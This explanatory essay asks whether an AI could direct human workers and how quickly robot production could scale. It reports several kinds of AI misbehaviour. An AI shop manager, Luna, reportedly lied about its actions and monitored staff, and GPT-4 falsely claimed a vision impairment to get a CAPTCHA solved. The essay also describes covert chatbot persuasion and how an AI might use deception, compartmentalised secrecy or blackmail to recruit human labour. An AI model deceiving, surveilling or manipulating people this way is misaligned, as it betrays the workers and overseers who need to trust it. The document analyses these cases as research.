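| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken switch to physical work |
| Together | About 10 | |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. If output rose tenfold over three years, it would multiply by about 2.2 each year. American aircraft output grew faster than that in 1941 and 1942, but aircraft makers could draw workers and metal from the rest of the economy, while Forethought's estimate covers all physical production.

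### Advice for each worker

For the first factor, Forethought also cites the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. Pay is weak evidence of productivity, because a labourer may earn more for living in an expensive city, doing dangerous work or belonging to a union. Comparisons within a firm are better, since the workers usually share the same equipment. But an AI can close only the part of the gap between workers that comes from knowledge, not the part that comes from strength or steady hands. Faster work also doesn't always raise output in proportion. If a machine operator spends half of each shift waiting for the machine, working twice as fast the rest of the time raises output by only a third.

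The best evidence on live AI advice comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' software questions by text chat. Some of the agents got a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. During each chat, the tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Agents on the same team got the tool in different months because places on the training course for agents were limited, so the economists could compare agents who had just received it with colleagues still waiting for it.

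With AI assistance, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled agents solved 30% more. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

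The support tool is some evidence for Ajeya Cotra's view that AI can learn tacit knowledge from workers, since it seems to have picked up habits that the best agents had never written down. Some of this knowledge then passed to the other agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. But the employer already had a written record of every chat. Few building sites have a comparable record of how a good electrician works, so an AI would first have to collect one.

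There is less evidence for physical work. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2017, Magid Abraham and Marco Annunziata described a General Electric technician wiring a wind turbine's control box. The technician performed 34% better the first time they used a headset that displayed instructions. The result comes from one person doing one task, and both writers had an interest in the technology. Abraham was an executive at a company that sold such software, and Annunziata had been General Electric's chief economist.

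### Better-run firms and more hands

The second factor, a threefold gain from better organisation, is the largest and probably the least well supported. Top firms often have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more. They also tend to hire better workers, so the threefold gap partly counts the first factor again.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of management more directly in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave randomly chosen large Indian textile plants several months of free consulting on practices such as quality checks, repairs and stock control. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year. A superintelligence could give better advice, and more of it, but 17% is far below a threefold gain.

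For the third factor, there are certainly enough people. Rich countries have far more workers in offices, shops and other services than in factories and on building sites. But workers who moved into factories and construction would need tools and machines. Suppose that output grows in proportion to the number of workers raised to the power 0.6, roughly labour's share of income in rich countries. Doubling the workers without adding equipment then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The wartime aircraft industry took on far more workers, but its floor space grew nearly as much.

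Multiplying the gains from customer support (1.15), the Indian plants (1.17) and the extra workers (1.5) gives about a twofold rise. That is probably too low, because GPT-3 was a weak model and the Indian plants had only a few months of help. But a tenfold rise would need much larger gains from advice than these experiments found, or much more equipment. Even doubling physical output within a few years would be extraordinary for a whole economy.

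### Warehouses and delivery apps

Software already directs many warehouse workers to the next item to fetch, and some prefer it to a human boss. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bing Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half the workers received their lists of goods from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and half from a person. Those using the machine thought the process was fairer and collected goods about 16% to 18% faster. One likely reason is that they didn't suspect favouritism in who got the easy lists.

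Workers may like software less when it also evaluates their performance. Amazon's scanners record how fast each warehouse worker handles items and how long they stop, and its software can issue warnings automatically. The Verge reported in 2019 that one warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people in roughly a year for low productivity, although managers could overrule the system. According to The New York Times, Amazon's turnover among hourly workers before the pandemic was about 150% a year, which means it had to hire about 1,500 people a year for every 1,000 jobs.

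A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputed the findings, and the pace of work may not be the only cause. But an AI system that aimed to maximise output would have the same incentive to push workers too hard.

Chinese delivery apps had a similar problem. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the apps kept shortening the time allowed for each delivery. Riders met the new limits by speeding and running red lights, which made the limits look achievable. After a public outcry, the delivery company Meituan allowed riders up to eight extra minutes. An AI instructing builders could also set unsafe time limits if it timed their work without detecting skipped safety steps.

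Workers also learn to manipulate the software. In 2019 Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington, who had no union, told the television station WJLA that they switched off their apps together a few minutes before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and then the drivers switched the apps back on.

### Shops run by AI agents

In warehouses and delivery firms, people decide what the business does and software manages the details. A few experiments reverse these roles. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to Blooloop.

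Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers. It told interviewees it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always volunteer this, according to *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The article also reports early sales of about $2,000, against $15,000 spent on stock. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely.

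Luna was worse at managing people than at recruiting them. It made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including some for candles, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports. According to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and monitored the staff. A system error also led it to try to hire someone in Afghanistan.

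Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. At a café, another of the company's agents recruited a barista by screening applications, interviewing candidates by phone and making the offer. The experiments suggest that some people will take a job from an AI if a human company guarantees the wages. They provide little evidence about work under constant direction, since shop assistants mostly know what to do.

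An agent can also hire people for single tasks through existing services. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the organisation now called METR tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model. More recently, a website called RentAHuman has offered people's services directly to AI agents. A Wired reporter who signed up in early 2026 found that much of the work was publicity for AI start-ups.

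### What AI persuasion can achieve

AI can already persuade people more effectively than skilled humans can in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The AI moved them 6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After they had practised against the AI and studied its replies, the gap narrowed to 4.1 points.

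The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

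Getting people to work requires more than changing their opinions. In another of the experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

A few pence is a very small sacrifice, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. In the policy experiments, a shift of 12.9 points straight after the conversation with an AI had shrunk to 1.9 points when they asked again five to ten months later. Persuading someone to work in a special economic zone would require a more lasting effect, because the worker would have to keep turning up every morning.

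In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure showed a small effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

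The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. Four in ten never saw it mention basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Users rated it as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers deliberately used mild arguments. A determined company could use stronger ones, but people would be more likely to notice.

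Even open persuasion might not win over the neighbours of a new factory. In November 2026, local measures that would have encouraged data centres won an average of 20% of the vote. If an AI had talked to every voter and raised support for each measure by 21 points, the average measure would still have lost, with 41%. The real shift would probably have been smaller, because the researchers who measured the 21-point shift chose to study basic income, a subject on which people change their minds easily. Voters may also object to an AI campaigning at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion do not examine whether people find it legitimate.

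An AI has a better chance of persuading officials, partly because there are far fewer of them. In *AI 2027*, officials consult Agent-5 for hours every day and bring up weapons and factories themselves. These conditions are close to those in which AI is most persuasive.

### Pay, authority, deception and force

Pay is the most dependable way to get people to work, because they don't have to trust the employer's long-term plans. Paying a large workforce would be expensive but possible. Ten million workers at $100,000 a year would cost $1 trillion, about what Bank of America expects the world to spend on data centres in 2026. An AI would still need a company or a person to open a bank account, sign a lease and employ the staff, as Andon Labs did for Luna.

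Paid workers can leave, as Amazon's turnover figures show. AI direction might make this less damaging, because if most of the know-how is in the AI, a newcomer with an earpiece could be useful on the first day, and a worker who quits takes little knowledge with them. It wouldn't help if everyone stopped work at once, because extra copies of the AI couldn't pour concrete during a strike. Workers who knew that their factory would make the robots that would replace them would also have a good reason to demand more money while they still could. The shares that workers receive in *AI 2027* would help here, because people who own part of the factory also gain from the robots.

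Governments can force people to stay in their jobs when pay does not keep them there, but an AI would need a government's authority to do the same. The United States froze wages in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union imprisoned workers who left their jobs. In peacetime, courts and voters can take such powers away. The law may also limit what an AI manager can do. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which a human must take any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform. If a builder fell from an unsafe roof after following an AI's instructions, the builder's family would sue the company, and the company's insurer would probably want a person to check later instructions. Special economic zones could waive some of these rules, though the first worker deaths there would make the waivers harder to defend.

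Deception works best on small, separate tasks like the CAPTCHA, but it can work on a much larger project if each person sees only a small part of it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people helped make uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them did not know what it was for. Many of the machine operators were young women straight from high school, whose supervisors had taught them to keep a needle within a certain range. In one contest, they outproduced the scientists who had developed the equipment.

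Oak Ridge is an encouraging precedent for AI-directed labour, since its workers ran the machines very well without understanding them. But a wartime government provided guards and censors, and the secret had to last only about two years. An AI using private contractors would have less protection. Once a journalist or a suspicious worker exposed the plan, willing helpers might stop, and officials could freeze the bank accounts funding it.

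Coercion requires somebody to carry out the threats. Without police or armed robots, an AI would mostly be limited to blackmail, which might control a few important people but not a construction workforce. Each victim might also go to the police. In *AI 2027*, even Agent-5 uses blackmail only rarely, when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. It gets nearly everything it needs by paying people and giving them good advice.

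### Whether people would accept it

In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discussed an AI population that depended on unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. An AI could then make all of a society's important decisions and tell a group of humans exactly what to do. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

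One reply is that many people already take orders from software. Warehouse workers follow a scanner from shelf to shelf, and drivers accept jobs from an app they can't argue with. They may dislike it, but most need the money, and in *AI 2027* the pay is far better than Amazon's. The Alibaba experiment suggests that some workers would prefer an AI to a human supervisor.

The example of warehouses and taxis doesn't fully answer Lee, who was describing an AI that ran the whole society. It is better evidence that people will follow an AI's instructions at work than that they would accept its political control. An Amazon worker follows a machine's instructions, but people own the company and the law limits what it can demand. Someone might happily let an AI explain how to fit a pump and still vote against letting it decide what the country builds.

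How people feel about such work would also depend on how much choice they had. The support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could ignore the AI, and fewer quit after getting it, especially among newer agents. Amazon's warehouse workers had much less freedom, and they left in large numbers. A builder following an AI's design for a factory that no human fully understood could hardly ignore the instructions, so the job might feel more like the warehouse work.

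## How fast robots could be built to replace workers

An AI that directed human workers would depend on them until it had enough robots to do their jobs. In an April 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how fast factories could supply robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that money was unlimited but that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers ran the expansion, and they mostly left out robots helping to build more robots. They think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible about three years after demand takes off, while others have suggested a billion.

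### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Companies already buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600. Humanoid production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity.

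Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which took the year's total past 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, output in 2026 will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

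Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000. Many of the estimates rely on what the makers say.

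Few of these robots replace anybody. In April, IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% and warehousing and logistics at 5% for the first half of 2026. The growth so far shows that factories can assemble humanoids quickly, but it is little evidence of how many robots employers would buy as workers. Without a sudden jump in ability, forecasters expect far fewer than Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million. IDC forecasts just over 510,000 in 2030 and Bank of America 1.2 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*.

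### What past demand shocks suggest

Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war suddenly increased demand for a complicated product. The last column shows the annual production multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
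| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They then apply an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots. For quadrupeds, doubling every 10 months means an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, a doubling time of about 7 months. Multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, a doubling time of about 5 months. The same calculation gives roughly 8 to 20 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones, a slightly wider range than the 10 to 16 months in the report.

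The range from 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out rubber and drones. Omitting rubber is awkward because that industry started from almost nothing, much as humanoid robots have. The drone figure is low partly because it covers the whole world, while Ukraine's output more than doubled each year. Including both would give a range of 1.2 to 4.7, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

The top of the narrower range is also very optimistic for products that are already growing fast. At a multiplier of 5.1, quadruped output would rise about 130-fold in three years. Nothing in the table grew that fast even after its shock.

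Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. By then they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. That looks reasonable, since the annual rate was about 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and would have to double roughly every ten months to reach 200,000. Accelerated growth from then on would bring output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

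### Factories and the people in them

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford refitted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

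Tesla is now trying to switch from making cars to making robots in Fremont, California. It removed the assembly lines for two car models in 46 days to make room for a planned output of a million robots a year, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті*, a Ukrainian report from July 2026. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had begun making its Optimus humanoid there by late October, and that Elon Musk said customers might get theirs in 2027. But a million a year is about 19,000 a week, and *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was making several hundred a week in September. Reaching full production will probably be harder than clearing the floor. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took at least a year and a half to go from its first aircraft to full speed.

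Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the number of factories needed on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant in Oregon owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year, and Denain and Rivière assume the plant could reach 60% of that, or 6,000. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so their estimate requires 12 to 40 times the current output from the same floor space.

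Their estimate of the workforce seems too low. They suggest 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories, based on battery and car plants. But Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at that ratio the new factories would need

(110,000,000 ÷ 70,000) × 500 ≈ 786,000 workers.

Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's ratio gives a higher number of workers, but they expect larger plants to be more efficient. Those plants would have to be far more efficient for 120,000 workers to make 10 million robots a year. That is 83 robots per worker, compared with 12 at RoboFab even if its output reached 6,000 a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant, with about 20,000 workers, makes about 750,000 cars a year, or 37 per worker. If each robot took as much labour as one of those cars, making 10 million a year would need about 270,000 people.

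None of these figures includes the people who make the motors, sensors and gears, and car parts makers usually employ more people than car assembly plants. The total could therefore pass a million. Companies could recruit that many, since the American aircraft industry and its suppliers grew to about 2.1 million people in four years. But an AI trying to stop depending on human labour would first have to rely on a large new workforce that could strike or leave.

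### The shortage of precision reducers

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that exchanges speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. They have to be precise, because any looseness in the shoulder becomes a larger error at the hand.

Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world could make a year if robot makers got the entire current supply of each part.

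| Component | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, mostly for joints that carry heavy loads, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers. Each humanoid in the calculation uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of each type is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The real limit is lower because other customers, such as makers of industrial arms, also need reducers. Cameras, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot makers could increase output a hundredfold without running short of them.

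The calculation assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has dozens of small motors in its hands, and if other makers copied it, each humanoid could need at least three times as many reducers. The reducers in the fingers would also have to be very small, and existing suppliers may not be equipped to make them in large numbers.

More factories could start making reducers, though, because the parts only have to be accurate to micrometres, rather than nanometres as chips do, and don't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow about fourfold by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That would take many gear-cutting and grinding machines, which could run short as machine tools did in the Second World War.

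China is the easiest place to expand production of robot parts. Its reducer makers accept low margins and often work near the companies that assemble the robots. The German research institute MERICS says China's car and electronics industries can also switch to robot parts fairly easily. An American robot programme would probably have to buy from Chinese suppliers, as Ukraine's drone makers do, or accept a slower start.

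### Output by the end of 2030

After considering factories and parts, Denain and Rivière give these annual rates for the end of 2030, again assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

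The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Drone production can grow sooner because workshops can assemble drones without purpose-built factories.

If each robot lasted three years, producing 10 million a year would sustain a population of 30 million. Cotra and Lee guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, so robots could match them in number within a few years. The robots would also need to be capable enough and in the right places.

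Lee forecasts that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million robots. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest a faster start. If output was between 3 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the world would have built 100 million humanoids between late 2033 and mid-2035, six to eight years after the shock. This assumes that the robots are reliable enough for people to keep buying them.

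### A billion robots a year from car plants

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reasons from weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car plants turned out half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make

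0.5 × 135 billion ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years.

Todd expects people to want that many robots because they would become cheap. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, a thousandfold increase would cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing. As with the Liberty ships, some of the saving would probably require new equipment as well as practice.

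Todd calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct them. He notes that if companies couldn't convert car plants, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year, even if it doubled every year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, replied with two guesses. In the first, people expand robot production as if they needed robots to win a world war. Robot output then rises about tenfold a year and reaches a billion within five years. In the second, superintelligence directs the work and governments waive the usual rules, so output reaches a billion in about a year.

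The first guess at how fast robots could be built is faster than the wartime record. American aircraft output took two years, from 1939 to 1941, to rise ninefold. Heavy bomber output grew about eightfold in 1942, but only about sixfold over the next two years combined. Todd replied that nobody in the war had managed five years of tenfold growth.

*AI 2027*, published a few months later, has much slower growth in robot production than Kokotajlo's second guess. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, about an eightieth of a billion. One reason may be that the special economic zones only start operating in mid-2028.

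### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

Todd's figure of a billion is far above Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million largely because they count different things. Much of a car's weight is in steel panels, glass and seats, which don't help to make a robot's joints. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output, whereas Denain and Rivière's most optimistic case is a 30-fold increase. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that a single missing part can stop a large factory, and that the layers of suppliers every car plant relies on would have to convert as well. The reader added that robots need careful testing and calibration, and thought it would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

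Todd's method is still useful for the longer run, because weight gives a rough idea of how much industry is available to convert. Some of the car industry's suppliers could probably learn to make reducers, since automatic gearboxes already contain planetary gears, though less precise ones. Components are a better guide to the first few years, when the factories and suppliers for a billion robots don't yet exist.

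Management explains more of the difference between *AI 2027*'s view and Denain and Rivière's. The notes to *AI 2027* assume that superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as the United States and other countries did in the Second World War. A simple check suggests this is roughly fast enough for the scenario's robots. American aircraft output rose 45-fold in the five years from 1939 to 1944. The same growth in one year, starting from 200,000 humanoids, would bring output to 9 million a year, not far below the scenario's 12 million. Output would have to rise 5,000-fold to reach a billion a year.

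*AI 2027* acknowledges that its factor of five is a guess, but it isn't absurd. Willow Run took three years from groundbreaking to full speed, and a fifth of that is about seven months. The Shanghai plant reached trial production, though not full speed, in eight months. An AI could redesign a robot to use fewer reducers, find spare gear-cutting machines in other industries and tell new workers exactly what to do, but new machine tools would still take months to build and install. The scenario also relies on willing governments and workers, and Denain and Rivière's slower forecast needs many of the same people to cooperate for longer.

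### Hands, touch and training

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks today's humanoid robots won't be good enough to create that kind of demand. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure are training robots on the wrong data. They film people doing tasks, but video doesn't capture what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

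Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long. He also points out that engineers had been recording and transmitting speech and pictures for decades before AI could handle them, but have no comparable way to record touch.

A reader of Brooks's essay, whose laboratory builds robot hands, drew a different lesson from the match. The woman had used touch all her life, yet she found a way to do without it in less than half a minute. The reader added that soft robot hands can manipulate objects quite reliably without sensors, because the material adjusts to the object's shape.

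Reliability is a separate problem. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Lambert describes a report that the hands on Tesla's Optimus robot break, suppliers can't keep up, and the robot's AI can't apply what it has learned to new tasks. Better AI might fix the last problem quickly, but for the first two Tesla would also need stronger parts and more of them.

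Walking is also dangerous. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks, because its powerful leg motors can make a fall violent. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its weight by about eight, so a large robot may still be dangerous even if a small one seems safe. Safety officials are unlikely to let walking humanoids work close to people until makers solve this problem.

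In response to concerns about robot hands, Denain and Rivière argue that warehouse work, logistics and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. They also cite the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, as evidence that better software can make up for crude hardware. A robot with wheels instead of legs and two-fingered grippers instead of hands would also need fewer reducers, so it could be easier to make by the millions.

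Brooks partly agrees. He expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, many of them with wheels, grippers or suction cups, and his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots. But he rejects the claim that a robot could step into any human job without changes to the job. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

Companies can change many of the jobs to suit robots instead. Brooks gives the example of online shopping, where sellers have switched to soft packaging that suction cups can grip more easily. An AI designing a new factory could go further by using parts that snap together and cables that a simple gripper can plug in. Existing power stations, mines and chip plants are harder to adapt, because people designed them for human hands and the owners can't rebuild them all at once. An AI might therefore staff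 its new factories with robots while still needing people to repair the old electricity grid.

Brooks also doubts that production would grow as quickly as these forecasts suggest. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argues that even software often takes 20 years to spread widely and that hardware takes longer, because companies have to build supply chains and customer support. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has an interest in sounding optimistic, but it also told Global Times that making a prototype, setting up supply chains and maintaining robots for years are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Even so, AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, more than the world made in 2025.

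Some of the data that Brooks considers missing would have to come from workers. He describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a glove. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the resistance in the robot hand's joints. If this works for skilled jobs, companies could send such gloves to thousands of electricians and mechanics, but they would need to persuade those workers to help train their replacements.

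## How fast an economy without human workers could grow

If robots could do every physical job, including building more robots, a shortage of people would no longer limit how much an economy could make. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast such an economy could grow: physical output could double about once a year. The fastest doubling of world output so far took 15 years.

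Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do at a competitive price, that robots are good enough for it to use, and that there is no other new technology. His calculation therefore starts after engineers have solved the problems with robot hands and training, and he doesn't predict when they will do so.

### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

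An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The US government's latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

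The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and starts the year with 100 machines and 1,000 tonnes of steel. Fifty of the machines make 40 tonnes of steel each. The other fifty each use 20 tonnes of steel to build two new machines. At the end of the year the economy has 200 machines and 2,000 tonnes of steel, so it has doubled in size and can double again the next year.

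Any other split is slower. With 60 machines making steel and 40 building machines, the economy would end the year with only 180 machines and more steel than they could use. With 40 making steel, it would have 200 machines but only 1,600 tonnes of steel, too little for the next year. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that, in general, the maximum growth factor is the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed the amount used as input.

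Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this to 398 of the American industries. It also allows for machines that last several years and wear out gradually. For each good, at growth rate *g*,

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × existing stock of equipment.

The calculation gives the largest *g* for which this holds in every industry at once. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *g*. The table starts with workers who cost nothing and adds one complication at a time. "Round the clock" allows for maintenance.

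| Complication added | Doubling time, today's hours | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than one without human workers could, because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless without people to staff them. In the fastest-growing automated economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% now, and construction would make up nearly 20%.

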